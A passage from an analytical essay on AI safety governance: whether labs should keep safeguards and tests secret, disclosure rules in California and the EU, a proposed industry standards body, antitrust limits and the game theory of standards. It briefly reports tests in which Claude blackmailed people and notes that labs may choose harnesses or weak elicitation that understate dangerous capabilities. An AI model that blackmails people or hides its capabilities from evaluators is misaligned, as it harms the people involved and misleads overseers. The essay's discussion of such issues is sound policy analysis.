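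The fourth argument is that copying another company's safeguard can let a rival release a dangerous model sooner, if it would otherwise have waited until it had an adequate safeguard. The protected model may still do some harm, and the staff who would have built the safeguard can work on a more capable model instead. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists preventing this among the possible benefits of secrecy. A lab that has to build its own protections has fewer resources for increasing its models' capabilities, and it may understand those protections better.

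Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make models behave as people intended, and then made commercial chatbots possible. A reader of the essay saw the same overlap between safety and capability as a problem in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models on work that people cannot easily check.

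The argument assumes that the rival would wait for a safeguard before moving ahead. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases P(doom)*, an essay whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, assumes the opposite. It argues that without regulation, cautious labs adopt safety measures and slow down, while reckless labs ignore the measures and move ahead. Copying a safeguard saves a reckless lab no time, because it would have moved ahead without one.

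The expected harm depends on the rival's behaviour, as a simple example shows. Suppose an unprotected model causes four units of expected harm a month and a protected one causes one. Rivals that insist on having a safeguard need six months to build it, and other rivals never build one. The table shows the expected harm over the first year.

| Rival's behaviour | Harm without copying | Harm with copying |
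|---|---|---|
| Waits until it has a safeguard | 6 | 12 |
| Releases at once but uses a free safeguard | 48 | 12 |
| Releases at once and ignores safeguards | 48 | 48 |

In an example with invented numbers, copying a safeguard doubles the harm from a rival that would otherwise have waited, but cuts the harm by three quarters for a rival that will use a safeguard only if it is free. Secrecy therefore reduces harm only in the first case.

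*On closed-door AI safety research* favors sharing, arguing that the world is strictly safer if every lab can use the same techniques, even if some labs choose not to. It also notes that self-driving car companies must demonstrate safety before deployment, whereas developers of language models need not. The compulsory tests that Hassabis and OpenAI have proposed would therefore strengthen the argument for secrecy, since a lab without adequate safeguards might then have to delay deployment.

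### What the law lets companies withhold

Lawmakers have accepted some of these arguments. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These are separate grounds, so a company can keep a method confidential for commercial reasons even if publishing it would not help an attacker.

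A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law lets a company use a system card as its transparency report, in which case these rules apply to the card.

The redaction rules do not cover details that a company never had to include. The law calls for summaries and, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could probably leave out the score at which a classifier blocks a request without marking a redaction, and readers would then have no sign that the company had withheld something.

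The European code distinguishes between what officials see and what the public sees. Under the European Commission's text, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model, except where national security law requires redactions. The report describes all the safety measures in place, their limitations and how they meet the code's requirements. It also covers the model's security.

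Under the code's publication rule, reproduced online in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, the public receives at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies remove anything that would undermine their protections, as well as "sensitive commercial information", and the rule does not require them to describe what they removed.

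In California, the public gets an explanation for each redaction but cannot check it against the full text. Officials in Brussels can check the full text, but the public may not know what has been redacted.

The European system also creates roughly the kind of government file that Villasenor warned about. Two months before the code came out, he told the hearing that policymakers outside the United States had less reason to worry about damage to American companies' trade secrets. California limits this risk for the reports of critical safety incidents it collects. It exempts them from its public records law and requires agencies to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity when sharing them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

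### Safety research that labs do not publish

Labs face the same choice about safety research, and some of their current and former employees have described how their labs make it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products.

*On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models.

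People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but most of their work went unpublished. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said the company published most of its research on existential risks, though he said his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, who had left the company, remembered resistance to publishing such work on several projects. Another former employee said it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution.

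In 2023, a prominent Anthropic staff member said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. A lead researcher there later gave a similar account and mentioned that publishing takes effort.

These accounts make it very likely that labs withhold some safety research, but they are much weaker evidence of why. The essay suggests that ordinary reasons probably explain most of the withholding. Writing a good paper takes time, and teams under pressure to release a model will apply a result before they write about it. Many useful engineering improvements also seem too small for a paper. The essay proposes comparing how often labs publish safety research and other research over time, which would be better evidence than anecdotes.

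When labs keep safety techniques private, for whatever reason, they may repeat each other's work and release models that an unpublished technique would have made safer. External researchers have to guess which problems the labs are already working on. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. Felstead found no public indication that the agreement covered ways to counter those threats, and very few public details about how the sharing works.

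### Trade secrets and missing protections

The main reply to the case for secrecy is that secrecy can hide a weak safeguard as well as a valuable one. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests two motives that none of the four arguments would justify. A lab might conceal a safety technique because it is too expensive to use and the lab expects criticism for not using it. It might also conceal a problem it has not solved, and in both cases it would protect its reputation while leaving users unprotected.

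The essay compares this with General Motors, which knew that a faulty ignition switch could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. The company took about ten years to recall the 2.5 million affected vehicles. It paid compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths. The case concerns a known defect, not a confidential safeguard, but outsiders would have had similar difficulty telling the two apart.

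AI companies' published policies do little to help. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

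Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Companies also tended to promise to develop protections without saying in advance what they would be. Because the scores measure only written commitments, a company with excellent confidential safeguards could score as low as one with hardly any. The scores are therefore limited evidence about an individual company, but this also supports the reply, because careful readers of the policies could not tell the two apart.

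Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. One reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that news articles had vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model blackmailed people. The reader thought the press had punished Anthropic for being the only company to publish such research openly. Another reader disputed this and blamed the way Anthropic had presented some of the behaviour. If the first reader is right, a company that reports a bad result may look worse than one that says nothing.

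Villasenor told the House Judiciary Committee that, in his view, a company can own a trade secret in an algorithm that none of its employees understands. But if the company sues someone in an American court for stealing the algorithm, it has to describe the secret in enough detail for the court and the defendant to identify it. Claiming whatever is inside a working system would not be enough. A company that withholds details of a safeguard could similarly be required to show an inspector that the safeguard exists and works.

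Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a former member of OpenAI's board, argued at the same hearing that secrecy and oversight are compatible. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, she said the US government has a national security interest in both protecting the leading companies' trade secrets and monitoring what they build. She said that models, algorithmic secrets and data sets most need protection, while the public most needs to know about matters such as tests of dangerous capabilities and how companies manage risk. Where the two overlap, she would let companies share information with the government through secure channels or with independent auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

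Safeguards involve both algorithmic secrets, such as a classifier's design, and information about risk, such as the share of harmful requests the classifier misses. A company can usually disclose that share without disclosing the design.

### How far the arguments apply to tests

The case for secrecy is strongest for how a safeguard works. Only parts of it apply to test suites, and very little applies to evaluation protocols.

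| Reason for secrecy | Workings of a safeguard | Test questions and answers | Protocol and overall results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on investment | Strong if customers value the safeguard | Weak, unless the developer sells the test | Very weak |
| Help to attackers | Strong for details | Strong for working jailbreaks | Limited to results that reveal an unrepaired weakness |
| Hazardous content | Applies to some classifier training data | Strong for expert material on weapons | Very weak |
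| Faster release by a rival | Depends on whether the rival would wait | Weak | Weak |

Companies spend money on tests, but a test doesn't protect anyone until somebody acts on its result. A rival that receives a free biology test still has to build a safeguard if its model does badly. The test might save the rival time, but it might also reveal a danger that delays the release.

The hazardous content of a test is a good reason to restrict access to the questions, but it does not justify concealing how many attempts a company allowed or how it counted refusals. Nor does it justify keeping the questions from competitors that can store them as securely as the company that wrote them.

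Results are harder to classify because a bad one can show attackers where to look. If SecureBio had found the DNA-screening weakness in a model already in public use, announcing it before OpenAI fixed it would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit it. That justifies a delay while the developer fixes the weakness, but gives little reason to withhold the result afterwards.

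## The concern that leading labs will write the rules for their rivals

Some critics of shared standards worry about who writes the tests and care little whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic loses a secret. The largest labs could choose tests that their own products pass easily but that competitors can pass only at great cost, or tests so mild that nobody has to change anything.

Mostly competitors fear that the leading labs will write the rules for their rivals. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez says AI needs guardrails, but he sees the dispute as being over who writes them, who takes part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

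Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, has a related suspicion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Ferguson was talking about companies that ask for regulation and permission to coordinate at the same time, so he wasn't judging common tests themselves.

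Civil-society critics worry more about weak rules. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues from the record of financial regulation that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and encourage competition.

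Mark Zuckerberg of Meta goes further than any of them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. Meta, like Cohere, has a commercial interest in its position.

This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A self-regulator is vulnerable to capture from the start, because the industry creates the body, pays for it and supplies much of its expertise. Giving more companies a vote makes it harder for three labs to burden the rest, but it can worsen another kind of capture, because some of the new voters may want weak rules for everyone.

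### How a test can favour its authors

A standard can favor some developers without looking biased. Suppose a protocol for testing safeguards gives credit for classifiers, monitoring and access limits. A company that offers its model only as an online service can use all three, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce them, because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. The open-weight model would score badly however reliably it refused harmful requests.

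The developer's complaint would be only partly fair. A downloaded model does lack those protections, and if it could help someone make a weapon, a test should reveal the extra risk. A fairer protocol would measure how much effort an expert attacker needs to get dangerous help, whatever safeguards the model has. Open-weight models might still do badly, but a developer that protected one in another way, such as by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, would have a chance to show that it worked.

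Fixed costs also burden small companies more. If a full set of tests and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $200 million would spend 5%. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small developers this cost, so whoever defines a frontier model would largely determine which companies pay it.

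A less obvious way for a lab to shape a standard in its favor is through the choice of harness. A developer benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, so it has a reason to prefer a harness that does not show everything its model can do. For example, a hacking test without the kind of context-management features that helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 could make a model look safer than it is.

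Member companies might also gain an advantage over outsiders if engineers they lend to the body write its test questions. Those engineers would know the questions even if the body kept its tests secret, as Hassabis proposes.

### What SAFA would do

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

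Most of the public detail about SAFA comes from that second article, which relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated these details, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that Stan's publication had not independently verified them. By early December 2026 the companies had apparently neither launched SAFA nor named anyone to lead it.

The fullest account of the plan is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would have these functions:

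- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors
- setting the standards and benchmarks that decide which models need an assessment

Competitors have most reason to watch the last of these, because whoever sets the benchmark also decides which companies bear the cost.

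The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up with frontier models and want to supplement its tests. How the two bodies would divide the work was still undecided, as were the rules for membership. Stan adds that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

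Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. They would avoid the early costs, but they might have no say in SAFA standards that could apply to them if their models later reached the relevant threshold. According to 李, some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

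The possible leaders are politically mixed. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. The people under discussion for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

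Both scientific candidates know the subject very well, and both would have conflicts of interest to manage. Christiano would help write standards for a company linked to his board. Barnes's organisation evaluates AI models, and SAFA might have to decide whether such evaluators qualify for its certificate.

### The difference that federal oversight makes

The labs modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can reject FINRA's rules, and a broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. SAFA, as its founders planned it in September, would also be a private body, but without this federal oversight.

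| Feature | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Approval of new rules | The SEC approves most major rules after public comment | No government approval |
| Limit on harm to competitors | Rules may not burden competition unnecessarily | General competition law only |
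| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |

The founders originally wanted government involvement. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order. 李 reports that the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it, while Stan reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, since opposition from two such prominent companies could easily have influenced officials.

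The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. This history counts against the suspicion that the three designed SAFA to escape federal supervision, but it doesn't make a body they control more impartial. Zuckerberg's opposition to a public body may also have helped produce a private one whose standards could later apply to Meta.

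### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the administration and six companies adopted a different kind of self-regulation, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their voluntary four-point plan centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

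Company representatives met the administration's AI task force on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to these dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not access systems in unexpected ways |
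| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The Accord includes two of the companies that had opposed a new regulator, perhaps because it requires so little of them jointly. The standards are internal to each company, so no signatory has to accept a test that a rival wrote. But two auditors may then measure two companies against different standards, and their reports could be as hard to compare as the SWE-bench scores were. The companies have also promised to hire auditors by a set date, but SAFA, which would certify auditors, may not exist by then.

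### What American competition law forbids

SAFA's founders compete with one another, so American law limits what they can agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section to ban only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must also prove an agreement. Companies that each decide alone to do the same thing do not violate section 1, even if they were watching one another.

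Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se". These include price fixing, bid rigging, the division of customers between competitors, and most bare agreements to produce less. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a standard that lets buyers compare products. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

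Under US antitrust law, safety alone does not justify an agreement that restricts competition. An engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not challenge that decision by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

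Congress extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to standards bodies in 2004, giving them some protection. A court must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's standards work, including its use of the standard to check products. Successful private plaintiffs can normally collect three times their losses, but a body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work owes only the actual losses for the activities it disclosed.

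SAFA would not get this protection automatically. The Act covers organisations that develop voluntary standards by consensus, through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. A body that three companies ran by themselves would have trouble meeting that description. The protection also covers only the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they did through it.

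Companies now have less official guidance on such questions. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how they would apply antitrust law to collaboration between competitors, without replacing them. The guidelines had said that the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the affected market. The underlying statutes and court decisions did not change. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department is considering new guidance.

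In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let labs have certain conversations about safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Antitrust enforcers from both parties doubt that labs need one. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, has offered to meet with any lab that has a concern. Sam Altman agrees at least that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

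### A common test, shared safeguards and a delayed release

An agreement on a common test carries less legal risk than anything else the labs could do together. It lets customers compare models and leaves each company free to decide what to build, when to sell it and how to protect it. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. The risk grows if the test becomes a condition of doing business, for example because cloud providers refuse to host a model without SAFA's certificate. It grows further if the test excludes a competitor without a good technical reason.

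Leading firms can use a standards body to block a rival, as makers of steel electrical conduit did in 1980. A private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel side had broken none of the association's rules, but in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give the leading producer of steel conduit immunity from the plastic maker's antitrust claim.

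Exchanging details of safeguards is somewhat riskier, although officials have accepted a similar practice. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, their statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. By analogy, two labs could probably tell each other about a jailbreak and how to block it, which the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement partly covers, but they should not share the date of their next release or the size of their computing budget.

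An agreement to share safeguards can also become an agreement not to compete on them. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers, which had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls. The department alleged that they had used the arrangement to delay these devices, since no company had to fear that a rival would install a better one first. The carmakers settled without admitting this. Labs that exchanged classifier designs would be in a similar position if they also agreed not to deploy anything stronger.

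An agreement to delay a release carries the most legal risk of the three, because it directly limits what the companies sell and a court could treat it as an output restriction that is illegal in itself. Even under the rule of reason, the labs would need a justification other than the claim that competition is dangerous. The 2014 statement offers little help because, according to Mondaq, it does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

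A testing requirement can be hard to distinguish from an agreement to delay. If SAFA required 30 days of testing before each release, every member would release later than it otherwise could. A court would probably ask whether the evaluators needed the 30 days. It would also matter who decided what happened after a bad result. A company that holds back its own model after it fails is making a separate decision, but companies that promise one another to hold back their models, as in the scheme by Alaga and Schuett that Felstead describes, have made an agreement.

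### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this reduces the value of a subscription. They argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

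The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis expressed support for it the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior staff at several labs, that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down for safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

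The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Executives who praise a rival's essay have not promised to do anything, and Anthropic announced its first step, access for outside evaluators, as its own commitment. Altman's reply that OpenAI would do the same is closer to an exchange of promises, but it concerned evaluators, not the speed of development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown made their subscriptions worth less. None of the four companies had responded to the allegations by 19 September.

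The suit does not target SAFA or common tests, but it shows the labs that support from officials can't protect them from every lawsuit. The Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration and say whether it currently intends to challenge it, but private plaintiffs can still sue. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against joining even a harmless standards project, particularly one whose members also talk about slowing down.

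### Open membership and outside governance

Supporters of a common body can reply that capture depends on how the body is built. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues more generally that the effectiveness of a FINRA-style regulator will depend on design choices. The conditions in the 2004 amendment are a reasonable place to start. If SAFA let any affected developer join, prevented one group of interests from dominating and heard appeals, it would have a better claim to legal protection, and a developer like Cohere would have somewhere to take its complaint.

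Companies that distrust the leading labs sometimes accept common standards. In November 2026, Cohere and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, six other companies and six governments. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to permit some independent testing. This fits Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having rules. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

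A body with wider membership will work more slowly, because it needs agreement from companies with very different products, and it may settle for whatever its least willing member will accept. The vote on plastic conduit also shows that a well-organised group can take over an association that anyone may join. Seats for independent scientists, evaluators and civil-society groups would help with both problems if they can outvote the companies and do not depend on them for income.

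Funding is a weak point in any such arrangement. Hassabis expects most of a standards body's funding to come from industry, because the body would have to pay for leading researchers and large amounts of computing power. A company that gives voluntarily can threaten to stop after a bad result. A fixed levy on all members, agreed for several years in advance, would remove most of that leverage.

Other proposals take the final decision away from the companies. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would have a federal regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The regulator could raise the standards but never lower them, which would guard against the industry gradually weakening them. Steele's narrow role for self-regulators could fit into such a system if an industry body wrote the technical protocols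 and a public agency could reject them.

Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before deployment, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Until a legislature or an agency takes over these decisions, SAFA's founders would choose its first chief executive, auditors and definition of a frontier model. Unless companies that joined later could reopen those choices, their membership would have little effect.

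## How safety differs from a commercial standard

Most technical standards exist so that products from different companies work together. Economists have explained why many of these standards spread without a regulator, and their reasoning applies to some of what AI developers might share, such as a common format for test results. It doesn't apply to a costly safeguard, because a developer can gain by dropping one that its rivals still use.

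### Why commercial standards spread

A telephone becomes more useful to its owner as more people get one, which economists call a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, wrote the price a customer would pay as r + v(y), where r is the value of the product on its own and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of y users. The extra value rises with the number of users, though each new user adds less than the one before. The effect can also be indirect. Someone buying a personal computer in the 1980s cared how many others had similar machines, because a larger group attracted more software.

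A common standard enlarges the network that each customer can use. If two telephone companies connect their systems, each customer can reach the customers of both. Without the connection, people have to guess which network will win, and a company may come to dominate only because people expect it to.

Companies don't always want a common standard, however. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when society would lose. Suppose a large firm earns 10 and a small one earns 2, and each would earn 7 if they paid to make their products compatible. Their joint profits would rise from 12 to 14, but the large firm would lose 3 and would veto the change. If the small firm paid it 4, perhaps as a licence fee, both would end up 1 better off. Katz and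 Shapiro conclude that firms reject more of the standards that would benefit society when they can't share costs in this way.

An industry can also remain with an inferior standard when firms don't know whether others would follow them to a better one, as Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways to reach a common standard: firms can adopt one independently, negotiate in a standards organisation, follow a leader, or use converters between incompatible products. Inspect has spread as evaluators adopted it independently, while SAFA would negotiate a standard.

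A company with a patent on part of a standard format can charge rivals for using it or refuse them permission. Charles Kindleberger's 1983 article *Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods*, which Link reprints in *The Economics of Standards*, gives three categories in its title. The metric system is a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A format open only to members of a consortium is closer to a collective good, and a patented format controlled by one firm is closer to a private good.

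Private ownership can help a standard spread. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that owners and contracts can solve many of the network problems that other economists treat as market failures. For example, the owner of a new format might sell it cheaply at first, expecting to profit once the network has grown. The owner of a safeguard against biological weapons has no such opportunity, because most of the people the safeguard protects will never sign a contract with its developer.

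### Two games

A simple game with invented payoffs shows the difference between a common format and a burdensome safeguard. Two labs each decide whether to adopt a standard. Each cell of the table lists lab A's payoff first, then lab B's.

| Who adopts | Common format | Costly safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only lab A | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Only lab B | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

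Once both labs use the common format, leaving would cut a lab's payoff from 3 to 0, so nobody has to police the agreement. The labs may have trouble getting started, since a lab that adopts the format alone gains nothing, but a public announcement or a respected standards body can solve that problem.

Choosing whether to apply the safeguard is a prisoner's dilemma. If B applies it, A gets 3 by applying it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops it, A gets 0 by applying it and 1 by dropping it. A does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both applied it.

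A fine of more than 1 for dropping the safeguard would remove the temptation. With a fine of 1.5, a lab whose rival applied the safeguard would get 2.5 by dropping it and 3 by applying it. If the rival did not apply it, the lab would get −0.5 by dropping it and 0 by applying it.

Labs that release many models may not need a fine. Suppose each lab applies the safeguard until it sees the other drop it, and then drops it for good. Let d be the weight a lab gives its next release relative to the current one. Applying the safeguard every time is worth 3/(1 − d). Dropping it is worth 4 now and 1 at every later release, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Applying it is better when d is greater than 1/3. If the rival needs two releases to notice, d has to be greater than about 0.58. A shared test that quickly exposes a missing safeguard therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain, even if it does nothing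 else.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The second finding is a reason for caution about the calculation above, since a lab that expects to lose the race may care little about later releases. But the experiment was highly simplified, and its participants risked far less than a company does.

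### Where a shared test fits

An interface such as Inspect closely resembles the common format in the table. Apollo expected to benefit more from Inspect as others adopted it, which is a network effect. Test suites also have a network effect, because each developer that uses a suite gives readers another score to compare.

Labs can agree that they want a common test and still argue about which one. If both labs use A's test, A might get 4 and B might get 2, with the payoffs reversed if both use B's. If they use different tests, each gets 0, so both prefer either shared test to a mismatch. Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules fits this version of the game.

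Following an evaluation protocol also involves some of the dilemma. A developer can adopt the agreed format but put little effort into elicitation, and outsiders may not notice. The agreement may therefore hold without enforcement while the quality of testing declines, unless somebody checks the work.

A required safeguard is much closer to the second game. It uses computing power, turns away some customers and can delay a release, while much of the benefit goes to others. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *International "Standards" and International Governance* that the suitable mix of private and public governance depends on the kind of spillover a standard addresses. Their argument suggests that an AI industry body could settle on a reporting format by itself but would probably need a public authority, or some other source of penalties, to make its members keep an expensive safeguard.

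Tassey (1999), in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets*, similarly divides standards into those for elements of a product and "nonproduct" standards, and thinks the two need different strategies. A test method would be a nonproduct standard, whereas a required classifier would be an element of the product. Tassey also stresses that standards are technical infrastructure with considerable public-good content, so companies left to themselves may invest too little even in tests they all want.

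The effect of a required safeguard also depends on which companies must adopt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak rules for the specialist alone can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both act as a commitment and can lead to better safety and performance than no regulation. A standard that covered only frontier labs, and not the companies building on their models, could leave the opposite gap, although the paper does not prove that this would also backfire.

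According to the commercial theory, if network effects were the main motive, the best-known labs should have resisted common tests and smaller ones should have demanded them. In 2026, however, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned SAFA, and Cohere and Meta objected. One reason may be that a common test doesn't let one lab's customers use another lab's network, so the leaders have less to lose than a telephone company does. Another of Katz and Shapiro's results fits these events better. When only part of an industry adopts a standard, its members can be too eager to standardise because they ignore the losses of the firms outside. This gives critics of a three-company body a reason for concern even if its founders have good intentions.

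### Weakest links and best shots

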